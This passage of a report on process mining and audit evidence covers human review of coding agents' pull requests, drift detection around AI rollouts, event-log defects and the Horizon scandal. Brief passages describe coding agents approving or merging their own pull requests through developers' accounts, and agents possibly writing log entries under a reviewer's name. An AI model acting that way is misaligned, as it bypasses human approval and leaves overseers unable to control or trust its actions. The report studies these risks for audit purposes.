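The choice of projects made a bigger difference than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Within the shared projects, people took part in reviews about equally often for agents' pull requests and for pull requests written by people. But about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. An instruction such as "fix the failing test" shows that somebody was involved, but not that they assessed the code.

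The 61% doesn't measure bypassed approvals, because many of these pull requests were never merged, and Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed even if someone approved it without a comment. Their total of 39,122 comments matches the number of discussion comments in *AIDev* (2026), which lists 28,875 review verdicts in a separate table. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) counted formal reviews directly and found at least one on 24.2% of the same pull requests.

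*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests, which are more relevant to whether approvals were bypassed. The share of agents' merged work without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for people's work. But 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer asked for the code but didn't write it, so an organisation has to decide in its rules whether such a review is independent before anyone can check compliance.

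Reviews may also be getting less thorough. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

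This is consistent with the fall in unreviewed merges, since more pull requests can get a human review while each review becomes lighter. It doesn't prove that approval has become a formality, because the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality.

### Merging without approval

People also skip approvals, and in one comparison they did so more often than agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five projects with 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests. Among pull requests that nobody but the author had approved, 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of the agents'. Once another person had approved a pull request, it was merged about 95% of the time, whether a person or an agent had written it.

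In one of these projects, an agent proposed deleting two lines of code, and its pull request stalled waiting for approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion. A colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The difference probably had more to do with who proposed the change than with the code. Nearly all the agent pull requests in the comparison came from one product, Devin, which works under its own bot account.

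That last detail limits how far the result applies. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* explains that Devin and GitHub Copilot have their own accounts, while OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's account. Those three opened about 71% of the 33,596 pull requests in the set. An agent that uses a developer's account may be able to merge its own changes, as the developer can.

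A coding agent may also be able to approve pull requests. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where AI agents issued approval and merge commands. The researchers searched the agents' transcripts for these commands and matched them with pull requests. They checked 30 matches by hand and found one mistake. A match shows that an agent issued the command, but a developer may have read the code first and told the agent to approve it.

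### One company's move to automated review

Private companies can differ from popular public projects. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had access to 196,212 pull requests from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Since January 2024, reviews had changed as follows:

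| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Approvals without a comment rose from a little over half of all human reviews to about 70%. Each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests, which may explain part of the change. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which gives no sign that the lighter review let through more serious faults. However, many faults never lead to a reversal.

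A conventional check for a missing human approval would flag up to 32% of the later pull requests. If the company's rules accept an automated review as sufficient, these are automated approvals rather than bypasses.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports more human review in open-source AI projects. Up to June 2026, people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter had a human review rate below 30%, so a few very active accounts can change the overall rate substantially.

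All these comparisons depend on recognising AI-written code, usually from a label or an agent's signature. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found such traces in 15% to 19% of GitHub projects in October 2025. AI-written code without a trace is counted as human-written, which can make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Following one summary through three claims

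Object-centric logs are also useful when several decisions rely on the same AI output. Suppose three people file insurance claims after one road accident. A model summarises the police report for claim 201, and the software reuses the summary in claims 202 and 203. The summary wrongly states that the cyclist had no lights. The insurer refuses claim 201 on 4 March and claim 202 on 6 March. On 10 March an employee working on claim 203 notices the mistake and corrects it.

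The insurer now has to find the other decisions that relied on the wrong text. In an ordinary log, the step "Generate summary" may belong only to claim 201, so claim 202 seems to have involved no AI. If the log copies the step into all three claims, an analyst might think the model produced three separate summaries that agreed with each other.

To trace the mistake, the insurer needs to store these identifiers:

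| Identifier | Why the trace needs it |
|---|---|
| Summary number and version | To distinguish the wrong text from the corrected one |
| Police report number and version | To check whether the mistake was already in the report |
| Number of the model run, and the model version | To find other summaries that may have the same fault |
| Claim number, each time the software reuses the summary | To list every claim that received it |
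| Decision number, linked to the summary version on screen | To find the decisions made with the wrong text |

The analyst starts with version 1 of the summary, follows its links to the decisions and finds the refusals of claims 201 and 202. Claim 203 links to version 2 as well, and its decision came after the correction. The insurer therefore has to reopen two claims.

Human checks should be recorded the same way. If an employee had checked the summary once, for claim 201, the log should link that check to the summary itself. Copying it into each claim would count one check three times, just as one approval was counted 40 times, once for each invoice.

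The trace breaks if an employee pastes the text into another claim by hand. The insurer could store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and search for other documents with the same code. This search finds only exact copies, because changing a single comma produces a different hash.

Relying on people to note the connection is risky too. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found references between agents' pull requests in only 4.2% of cases, and people had added nearly all of them. Many pull requests have no connection to record, so the figure doesn't measure how many links are missing.

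The dataset in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub and automatically links each session to its pull request, the computing job that ran it and the users involved. But it doesn't include commits as separate records or link the events on a pull request to individual sessions. If two sessions worked on the same pull request, an analyst would have to search the agent's detailed log to find which one made a particular change. The dataset also doesn't identify the model used in 25.3% of sessions, so a search for everything a faulty model had produced would be incomplete.

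*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes also recording which person or part of the organisation authorised what an agent does on its own. In the insurance example, that would show who had allowed the software to reuse a summary without another check.

### Adoption and cost

Software support for object-centric logs is growing. In 2024, *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* counted over ten process mining tools and libraries built on OCEL, and reported that the vendor Celonis used a similar model. According to van der Aalst, there were more than 50 process mining vendors by 2026, and their platforms were increasingly object-centric. Neither work estimates how many companies use such logs.

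The format also lacks the official backing that XES has. An IEEE working group tried for a year and a half to agree on a successor to XES but failed, partly because some members wanted a simple format and others a more expressive one. The OCEL team then released version 2.0 itself.

Van der Aalst, who helped write the OCEL standard, argues that object-centric data saves work because analysts can reuse it for different questions, but he gives no figures to support this. The argument is plausible because an analyst with an ordinary log often has to go back to the source system to study a different type of case. The first object-centric log is likely to take more work, though, because somebody has to decide which objects matter and find the data that connects them. In the Commitizen project, for example, more than a third of the commits had no usable link to a task, even though the project has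 a standard format for commit messages.

A company with one narrow question may not need the new format. If every approval has its own ID number and the flattened log keeps it, an analyst can count distinct ID numbers instead of rows. The 40 rows for the manager's click then count as one approval.

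## Travel-expense approvals at a Dutch university and dating a process change

Once analysts can count approvals correctly, they can check whether the numbers changed after an organisation introduced AI. Process miners call a change in how a process runs "concept drift", and they have methods for dating it from the log alone. A log of travel expenses from Eindhoven University of Technology is good for testing these methods, because the university changed its approval route around the start of 2018. The log's documentation doesn't connect that change with AI.

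### A log with a known change

The log, which Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma also used to test decision trees, contains travel permits, expense claims, prepaid travel costs and other payment requests. It covers two departments in 2017 and the whole university in 2018, according to *BPI Challenge* (2020), the competition page of the International Conference on Process Mining (ICPM). It includes 10,500 claims for domestic trips alone, with 56,437 events (van Dongen, 2020, *BPI Challenge 2020*).

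In 2018 a claim went first to the travel administration, then the budget owner, then the supervisor. Some claims also needed a director's approval. The budget owner's approval may be missing because one person was both budget owner and supervisor and approved only once, or because the budget owner did nothing for seven days and the software passed the claim to the supervisor. The log records roles instead of names, so an analyst can't check directly whether one person had both roles.

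Lu, Chen and Poon (2021), in *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams*, searched all five parts of the log forwards for the start of new behaviour and backwards for the end of old behaviour. For domestic claims, the old behaviour ended on 22 December 2017 and the new behaviour began on 6 January 2018. Only 72 events separate them, so the Christmas break explains most of the gap. The other four parts gave nearly the same dates. Before the change, a claim went to a "pre-approver" or a supervisor, and afterwards it went to the travel administration first.

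The method found the right date, but the log also expanded from two departments to the whole university at that time. Some of the difference between the two periods could come from the added departments handling claims differently. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare claims from the original two departments before and after the new year.

The process also changed slightly several times during 2017, a pilot year. Lu and colleagues' method detected none of these changes. It compared blocks of 2,000 events, and the domestic claims have fewer than 10,000 events from 2017, so the method could easily miss a small or brief change.

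### How a detector finds a date

Martjushev, Bose and van der Aalst, in *Change Point Detection and Dealing with Gradual and Multi-Order Dynamics*, build on a method that Bose and colleagues introduced to process mining. It works like this:

1. Put the cases in order of time and turn each into one or more numbers, called features. A feature can be as simple as whether a claim has a supervisor's approval, or it can measure how often one step follows another.
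2. Take two neighbouring groups of cases, called windows, and compare their features with a statistical test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the process had stayed the same.
3. Move both windows along and test again.
4. Where the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, split the windows into halves and repeat the test to narrow down the change point.

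Suppose supervisors approved 470 of 500 claims in the earlier window and 400 of 500 in the later one, and the remaining claims have no supervisor approval. If nothing had changed, each window should have about 435 claims with the approval and 65 without. All four counts differ from these expected values by 35. The chi-square test squares each difference, divides it by the expected value and adds up the results:

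chi-square = 35²/435 + 35²/65 + 35²/435 + 35²/65 ≈ 43.3

At the usual 5% level, a value above 3.84 indicates a significant difference. A value of 43 or more would occur by chance less than once in a billion comparisons.

The value rises and falls as the windows move past the change:

| Boundary between the windows | Approvals in earlier window | Approvals in later window | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
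| 500 claims before the change | 470 | 470 | 0 |
| 250 claims before the change | 470 | 435 | 14.2 |
| At the change | 470 | 400 | 43.3 |
| 250 claims after the change | 435 | 400 | 8.9 |
| 500 claims after the change | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The difference becomes significant when only about 120 claims in the later window come from after the change. Reporting the first significant result would date the change nearly 400 claims too early, so the peak is a better estimate.

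A detector makes many comparisons, and with a 5% threshold, about one in twenty gives a false alarm even if nothing changes. Lu and colleagues therefore report a change only after a long run of significant results.

Window size also affects the test result. With 50 claims in each window, the same percentages give a chi-square of 4.3, barely above the threshold. With 50,000, a fall from 94% to 93.6% would be significant, though it might have no practical importance. Analysts should therefore report the size of a change as well as its date.

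Martjushev and colleagues order cases by their first event. This can blur the date of a change in approvals, because a claim filed in December may be approved in January under the new rules. For a question about approvals, it makes more sense to order claims by the date of the decision.

The method can be very precise when a change is abrupt and the data are clean. In a synthetic log of 6,000 insurance claims, the process changed after claims 1,200, 2,400, 3,600 and 4,800. Martjushev and colleagues detected changes at 1,207, 2,415, 3,598 and 4,793.

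### Why gradual adoption is hard to date

Kraus and van der Aa (2025), in *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, distinguish four kinds of drift. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of drift | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new version replaces the old one at once | From 1 March, software approves all claims below €100 |
| Gradual | Both versions run side by side while the new one takes over | Supervisors start using an AI summary one by one |
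| Incremental | The process changes through a series of smaller steps | The limit for automatic approval rises from €100 to €200 and then to €500 |
| Recurring | The process switches back and forth between versions | Software approves small claims only during the busy weeks before year-end |

AI adoption can take any of these forms, but employees seldom all start using a new tool on the same day. Suppose the share of claims with a supervisor's approval falls from 94% to 80% as before, but evenly over 2,000 claims. Neighbouring windows of 500 claims then differ by at most 3.5 percentage points. Chi-square calculated from the expected counts peaks at about 3.7, just below the threshold, so the detector doesn't flag the change.

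Martjushev and colleagues suggest leaving a gap between the windows. With a gap of 2,000 claims, one window can lie entirely before the transition and the other entirely after it, which brings chi-square back to 43. But the analyst then knows only that the change happened somewhere in those 2,000 claims. To choose the right gap, the analyst also needs some idea of how long the transition took.

*Gradual Drift Detection in Process Models Using Conformance Metrics* (2022) measures how well recent cases match a process model and looks for changes in that match over time. According to the paper, few methods could detect gradual changes automatically, and those methods' results left room for improvement.

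An analyst may do better by examining each supervisor separately. If 40 supervisors start using a tool on 40 different dates, the university's overall figures change slowly, but each supervisor's figures may change abruptly. This analysis requires enough claims reviewed by each supervisor and a log that identifies the supervisors. The travel log doesn't identify them.

Even a perfect detector couldn't give a single date for a gradual change. The first supervisor may have tried the tool in March, half may have been using it by June, and the last may have started in October. An analyst has to decide which of these dates matters before comparing it with anything.

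### How accurate the detectors are

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (Sato, de Freitas and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers had no common datasets or measures for testing detectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection* (Adams, Pitsch and colleagues, 2023) then compared eight detectors on 90 synthetic logs with sudden changes. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that are reported, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

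Kraus and van der Aa later tested several of the same detectors, and a new one of their own, on logs with both sudden and gradual changes. Their detector divides a log into 200 periods and counts how often each step directly follows another in each period. It then shows the similarities between all pairs of periods as a single image. A computer vision model, trained on 40,000 synthetic logs, looks in this image for the patterns that different kinds of drift produce.

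| Detector | What it compares | F1, sudden changes (Adams and colleagues) | F1, sudden and gradual changes (Kraus and van der Aa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-measure, by Bose and colleagues | How reliably one step leads to another | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ProDrift | Sequences of steps, ignoring the order of parallel steps | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| RINV | Which steps follow each other | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| EMD | How common each complete sequence is | 0.83 | 0.64 |
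| Image-based detector | Similarity between periods | Not tested | 0.83 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different logs and different rules for what counts as a correct date. Adams and colleagues counted a date as correct if it fell within about 200 cases of the true change. Kraus and van der Aa allowed an error of up to 5% of the log, which is about 360 cases in a log of average size.

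Stricter limits on dating errors can lower the scores considerably. On a second set of shorter logs, the image-based detector scored 0.92 when its dates could be off by 2.5% of the log, but only 0.56 when the limit was 1%. It was better at detecting a change than at dating it. It also recognised only 62% of gradual drifts, compared with 76% of sudden ones.

Errors in the data can make process changes even harder to detect. ProDrift found 60% of the changes in clean logs but only 0.2% after Kraus and van der Aa's log generator inserted random errors into 30% of the cases. Lu and colleagues' method held up better, with an average F1 score (counting dates up to 10 cases off as correct) that fell from 0.85 on clean logs to 0.57 on logs with random errors.

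Detectors will probably do worse on real logs, which contain errors and overlapping changes, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much worse. Adams and colleagues left real logs out of their benchmark because the true change points in those logs are only partly known. If a detector found a real change that nobody had listed, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm.

When the true date of a change is unknown, researchers can at least check whether different detectors agree. On a hospital log, Kraus and van der Aa found one sudden change, around 12 June 2006. An older tool had found two, one around 7 July 2006 and another in November 2005. In an AI-assisted workflow, a difference of a few weeks could place a change before or after the introduction of the AI tool.

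### Approval changes that detectors can miss

Some detectors that score well are unsuitable for approvals. Lu and colleagues' method starts by looking for a step that follows another for the first time. In the example of the 1,000 claims, 30 of the first 500 already lacked a supervisor's approval, so the route without it was not new. The method would miss the increase from 30 to 100 because it can't detect a change only in how often cases take existing routes. RINV, which had the highest score in Adams and colleagues' comparison, has the same limitation.

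Most detectors also look only at the order of steps, so they miss the change if software takes over an approval and the order stays the same. To detect it, an analyst has to add the performer as a feature, for example by tracking the share of approvals made by accounts labelled as software. The travel log has such a label, but some performers are marked as unknown or missing, and a change in the share of those performers could look like automation.

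An approval can become a formality without changing the order of the steps or who performs them. If the log contains the acceptance rate or the time between opening and approving a claim, the analyst can track those instead and date a change in reviewers' behavior, whatever its cause.

In *Explainable Concept Drift in Process Mining*, Adams, van Zelst and colleagues look for changes in several aspects of a process, such as its performers, data and speed, and test whether the changes are related. This could reveal, for instance, that approvals became faster soon after more claims began to arrive with an AI summary. That finding would narrow down the possible causes, but something else could have caused both changes.

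### Attributing a change to AI

To connect a change with an AI tool, an analyst needs the tool's rollout date from a source other than the log, such as the record of when each department got access. The analyst should choose that date before searching for changes. If a company updates its AI tools every month, any change in the log will fall within about two weeks of an update, so a match is weak evidence that the update caused the change.

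A staggered rollout gives much better evidence. Suppose a university gives department A an AI tool for checking claims on 1 March and department B the same tool on 1 June, while department C doesn't get it. Supervisors send back these shares of claims:

| Department | January–February | March–May | June–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tool from March) | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| B (tool from June) | 10% | 9% | 3% |
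| C (no tool) | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In March, the share fell by 6 percentage points in department A and by 1 point in departments B and C. Subtracting that 1-point decline leaves a fall of 5 points in A that may be due to the tool. In June, the share fell by 6 points in B and stayed level in C. A university-wide software upgrade in March could explain one of the 6-point drops but not both.

The comparison assumes that the departments would otherwise have developed in the same way. That is doubtful if department A volunteered to go first because it had a new manager who wanted faster approvals. The university could reduce this problem by choosing the order of the departments at random, though with only three departments, chance differences could still be large.

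Each department may also have had changes of its own. To rule out staffing changes, an analyst can compare only supervisors who were there before and after the rollout. Comparing claims of the same type and value helps to rule out a change in the mix of claims. The analyst also needs to date upgrades to the expense system and changes in what it records separately, because these can produce an apparent drop when the work itself has not changed.

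Even if the tool caused the drop, supervisors may not have become less careful. The tool may have caught errors before the claims reached them, leaving less to send back. Planting a few faulty claims before and after the rollout would help separate these explanations.

The Eindhoven log doesn't allow such a comparison, even though the university introduced its process in two stages. The log has no 2017 records from the other departments, and by 2018 no department still used the old route.

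### A Nordic insurer's AI rollout

No published study appears to have dated the arrival of an AI tool from an event log alone. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it describes a course in which students look for drift in a synthetic log and use the results to reassess decisions about AI. It doesn't test whether anyone can detect a real rollout.

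The nearest real case comes from If P&C Insurance, which has about 4 million customers in the Nordic and Baltic countries. *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) studies how the company used a language model to find parts of claims that need special treatment (the company keeps the exact type confidential). Claim handlers had previously done this themselves and found about 70% of these parts. In tests before the launch, the best version of the model found 81%.

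The model went live in one line of business on 25 September 2024. For the next five months, it ran in parallel with the handlers, who worked as before. The model only suggested claim parts, and human investigators could then open an investigation. Khayatbashi and colleagues concluded that the model considerably increased the company's capacity but also changed the process in ways that needed further work.

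The launch date was known from the project, but it would also have been easy to find in the log, because the model's work appears as two new activities, "scan claim" and "predict claim part". Other organisations may also add AI checks as separate steps, and van der Aalst argues that digital projects often put them on top of existing procedures. The introduction of coding agents can be similarly easy to date when the agents sign their work. A drift detector is more useful when employees use AI within an existing step, which leaves no new activity in the log.

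The model and the handlers worked in parallel during the same months, so a seasonal change in claims is less likely to explain a difference in what they found than it would be in a before-and-after study. For each claim, Khayatbashi and colleagues kept only the latest note that existed before the model scanned it. This makes the evaluation of the model fairer, because a handler may have added the decisive information after the scan.

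The study compares what the model and the handlers found, but doesn't test whether the model changed the handlers' work. They may have become less thorough once they knew software was checking the same claims. The company could test this by comparing the share of relevant claim parts that handlers found before and after 25 September 2024, preferably alongside a line of business that didn't have the model.

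## Recording defects in hospital logs and the Post Office Horizon system

Counting approvals and dating a change rely on the times, names and case numbers in the log, which are often wrong. *Event Log Imperfection Patterns* (Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) catalogues eleven defects that recur in event logs, mostly from Australian hospital and insurance data. Hospitals are useful for studying such defects because busy staff enter much of the data by hand. The British Post Office's Horizon system had a more serious problem, because an entry could appear to come from somebody who hadn't made it. Neither the hospital studies nor the Horizon case concerns AI-assisted approvals, so applying their findings to such approvals is an inference.

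### How six defects change a verdict

Suppose an insurer requires an approval before every payment, and two approvals for large claims. These invented claims show how a defect can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion:

| Defect | What happened | What the log contains | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a form stamps every field | Check documents 10:02, confirm amount 10:15, approve 10:20 | All three steps at 10:20:00 | The reviewer spent no time on the checks |
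| Late entry | Approve 14:00, pay 14:10 | Pay 14:10, approve 17:30 | The insurer paid before anyone approved |
| Date without a time | Pay 09:00, approve 15:00 | Approve 00:00, pay 09:00 | The approval came first |
| Several names for one step | Score, approve, pay | Score, authorise, pay | Nobody approved |
| Missing case link | Score, approve, pay | Claim 305: score, pay. File D-88: approve | Nobody approved claim 305 |
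| Duplicate technical events | One manager approves a large claim once | Approve, approve | The claim had both approvals |

Events recorded twice, or with a date but no time, hide real breaches. Auditors are unlikely to discover these mistakes because they seldom investigate a case that has passed the check.

Andrews, Emamjome and colleagues (2022), in *Root-cause Analysis of Process-data Quality Problems*, trace the first defect to software that logs nothing until the user clicks "Save". Some systems also log every field again each time a user saves the form, even if only one field has changed. If a clerk corrects a phone number the day after a payment, the log may gain a second "Approve" row with the clerk's name and the later time. An analyst could then wrongly report an unauthorised approver and a late approval.

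This defect is fairly easy to recognise because the same group of steps shares a timestamp in case after case. The analyst can treat the group as one step and avoid measuring the time within it.

Goel, ter Hofstede and colleagues, in *Digital Health Data Imperfection Patterns and Their Manifestations*, looked for similar problems in 134,846 visits to a Brisbane emergency department between October 2019 and September 2021:

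| Problem | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Same time for becoming an inpatient and for leaving the department | 44,368 visits |
| No "ready to leave" before the actual departure | 11,068 patients |
| Order to admit the patient not after "ready to leave" | 18,037 patients |
| Time precise only to the hour | 22,226 events |
| Date without a time | 1,263 events |

According to the log, one patient left at 21:47 on 30 January 2021 but became ready to leave at 04:31 the next morning. Goel and colleagues think staff often entered data late because they had more urgent work. But an unexpected sequence may not be a mistake, since staff might sensibly order an admission before a patient is ready to move. You can't tell from the log whether such a sequence reflects good planning or a wrong timestamp.

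Some timestamps that seem too coarse may be exact, because about 15,000 of roughly 920,000 entries recorded to the minute would fall on the full hour by chance.

In *Process Mining Using Electronic Health Records Data*, Martin, Gielen and Bergs (2024) followed five nurses on a Belgian hospital ward for a total of 35 hours and compared the nurses' records with their observed work. The nurses usually recorded their work some time after a tour of their patients, and when they changed the default time, they tended to enter one approximate time for the whole tour. They sometimes recorded medication as given while they were still preparing the trolley.

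A reviewer could do the same with approvals, for example by marking forty claims as approved in the morning and reading them in the afternoon. To detect this, a system should store both the time of the entry and the time the user says they did the work. If a payment was made between those two times, only the user's word supports the claim that the approval came first.

Where the log has only dates, an analyst can report a range. Suppose an insurer made 1,000 payments, of which 930 were approved on an earlier day, 20 on a later day, and 50 on the same day. The insurer paid between 2% and 7% of the claims before approval.

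When a log appears to use different names for one step, someone has to judge whether the names mean the same thing. "Authorise" may be another word for "approve", or it may mean releasing the money afterwards. *A Multi-View Framework to Detect Redundant Activity Labels* (2021) presents software that suggests which labels are equivalent, based on their wording, the steps around them and other recorded data. Somebody who uses the labels at work should check the suggestions, because merging two different steps can hide the fact that one is missing. A system may also use one label for two different steps, such as opening a form to fill it in and opening it to read it.

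Event logs often split a case when it moves from one system to another. A hospital may give a patient one number in the emergency department and another on admission, so one stay appears as two cases unless somebody matches the numbers. Object-centric logs can also have missing links. *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory tests that are linked to the emergency visit but not to the intensive-care stay during which they took place. The process map then shows a long, unexplained wait before the first specialist consultation, although staff were running tests during that time.

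Duplicate technical events come from systems that log too much detail. An X-ray machine, for instance, may record every stage of its warm-up as well as the image. For approvals, counting distinct ID numbers solves this problem, as it did for the 40 invoices.

### Choices made before the analyst sees the log

A database administrator, rather than the analyst, usually extracts the data. Andrews and colleagues warn that the administrator's choices can distort the results.

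The choice of starting table can by itself determine the result. Suppose the insurer paid 100 claims but approved only 90 of them. If the administrator starts from the table of approvals and adds the matching payments, the log contains 90 claims, all with an approval. If the administrator starts from the table of payments, the log contains all 100 claims, including the ten without an approval. Both extracts are accurate, but only the second can be used to investigate bypassed approvals.

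A date format error can also corrupt timestamps. In some tools, "MM" stands for months and "mm" for minutes, so an administrator who confuses them gets the month where the minutes should be. An approval at 14:50 and a payment at 14:05 on the same day in March would both appear at 14:03, which hides that the payment came first.

Administrators may leave out cases for privacy reasons, because they think the cases are irrelevant, or to protect colleagues from scrutiny. If an insurer withholds claims by its own employees, for example, an audit will miss the claims whose approvers are most likely to have known the claimant. Staff may also add, change or delete records after an extraction, so an analyst who extracts March's claims in April and again in June can get two different logs. Analysts can investigate the difference if they keep the query, filters and extraction date with each log.

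Few published studies examine recording defects in event logs. Andrews and colleagues cite a review of 152 process mining case studies, only a small minority of which dealt with data quality in an informed way.

Accurate timestamps can still mislead if a target has changed what staff record. Australian public hospitals had financial incentives to get patients out of the emergency department within four hours. Many opened short-stay units that were next to or attached to the emergency department but were separate departments in the software. Moving a patient there ended the recorded emergency stay while care continued. In Queensland, the number of stays ending just before the four-hour limit rose markedly.

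Similarly, if an insurer sets a 24-hour target for approvals, reviewers might start giving provisional approvals after 23 hours. The log would then show faster decisions even if final decisions took as long as before.

### Horizon and entries under somebody else's name

A performer field can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. On the Belgian ward, only the nurse responsible for a patient could make entries in that patient's record. If a colleague did the work, the responsible nurse still had to enter it, and the log did not mention the colleague.

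At the Post Office, mistaken assumptions about who had caused shortfalls in branch accounts contributed to financial ruin and wrongful convictions. The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000 to record transactions and keep accounts. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supported, was not an AI system. When a branch's accounts showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster who ran the branch typically had to cover it personally, as Worden and Emery explain in *Charteris Foundation Report*, prepared for the later court case. The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon data.

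A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that software faults could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete transaction data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent.

Fujitsu's evidence about how such entries appeared changed during the case. One witness said that an entry inserted in the original version of Horizon would be recognisable by its counter number, which would be above 32. Another later confirmed that Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions through a branch's own counter, which could make them look as if they came from the branch.

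In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), drew the general lesson that a case needs careful expert and factual evidence. For process mining, that includes evidence about who could write to the log.

Two invented rows illustrate the problem. The last column is not in the log:

| Time | Counter | User | Entry | Who made it |
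|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:02 | 1 | R. Shah | Stamp sale, £12 | R. Shah |
| 16:40 | 1 | R. Shah | Cash adjustment, £500 | Support engineer |

An investigator who checked only the performers would attribute both rows to Shah. To find out who made the adjustment, they would need other records, such as the support team's access log and the request the engineer was working on. If the access log contains only logins, it may show that an engineer connected at 16:38 but not which row they wrote. A subpostmaster wouldn't normally have any of these records.

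Fujitsu's ability to insert entries doesn't prove that an inserted entry caused any particular shortfall. A software fault may have caused it, or somebody at the branch may have made a mistake or taken money. But if other people could write entries under a user's name, the name alone doesn't prove who made an entry, and anyone relying on the log to identify that person has to rule the others out.

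The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that a number of senior people had known the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted subpostmasters. The volume focuses on the suffering of those affected and on compensation. The rest of the report had not been published when the inquiry's chair gave an update in July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026).

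If administrators or AI agents can write under a reviewer's name, an organisation could protect itself by keeping a second record of every change and the account that actually made it. It would need to keep this record where neither the administrators nor the agents can alter it.

### Repairing a log

Some repair methods use conformance checking to find and fill gaps in a trace. The survey *Event Data Quality* (2020) describes methods that insert missing events, remove existing ones or swap two events until the trace fits the specified process.

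Repairing a log to match the documented procedure is dangerous when the question is whether a claim was approved. Claim 101 had the trace Receive, Score, Pay and a fitness of 0.75. The repair would insert Review and Approve, raising the fitness to 1. This would restore a real step if a manager had approved the claim by phone, but if nobody had approved it, the repair would add a false approval and remove the evidence of a bypass.

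Often more than one repair is possible. *Enhancing workflow-nets with data for trace completion* (2017) uses other data in the log to reduce the number of options. Suppose an insurer lets software approve claims up to €100 and requires managers to approve larger ones. If the log is missing the approval of a €400 claim, such a method would insert a manager's approval. This repair assumes the insurer followed its rule, which an auditor would want to test.

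Newer methods learn from the log itself. *A Deep Learning Approach for Repairing Missing Activity Labels in Event Logs* (2022) predicts the name of an unlabelled step from the steps before and after it, and did better than earlier methods on several public logs. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (2025) predicts all the missing details of an event, and performed well on two artificial logs and four real ones. If the missing detail is the performer, however, the method replaces a visible gap with the name of somebody who probably did the work. After Horizon, an auditor should be very reluctant to accept that name as evidence.

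Researchers usually test such methods by hiding known values and counting how many the software restores. A high score can be misleading when exceptions are rare. Suppose the names of 1,000 steps between Review and Pay are missing, and that 950 of them were "Approve" and 50 were "Waive approval". Software that always fills in "Approve" is right 95% of the time but finds none of the waivers. For an audit, accuracy on those 50 cases matters far more than overall accuracy. The test also hides only steps that took place, so it can't measure how often a method would insert an approval that never happened.

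Repairs based on outside evidence are much safer. An analyst can correct a date format by checking the source system, or add a phone approval after finding a record of the call. The original value should stay in the log beside the correction so that others can run the analysis with and without it. If ten claims lack an approval before the repair and none do afterwards, the finding that no approvals are missing comes from the repair. For this kind of reason, Suriadi and colleagues list the possible side effects of each remedy in their catalogue.

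Detecting defects without changing the log avoids this problem. *Enhancing Event Log Quality* presents 15 measures of timestamp quality, covering single events, activities, traces and whole logs, and tests them on three real logs with the help of practitioners.

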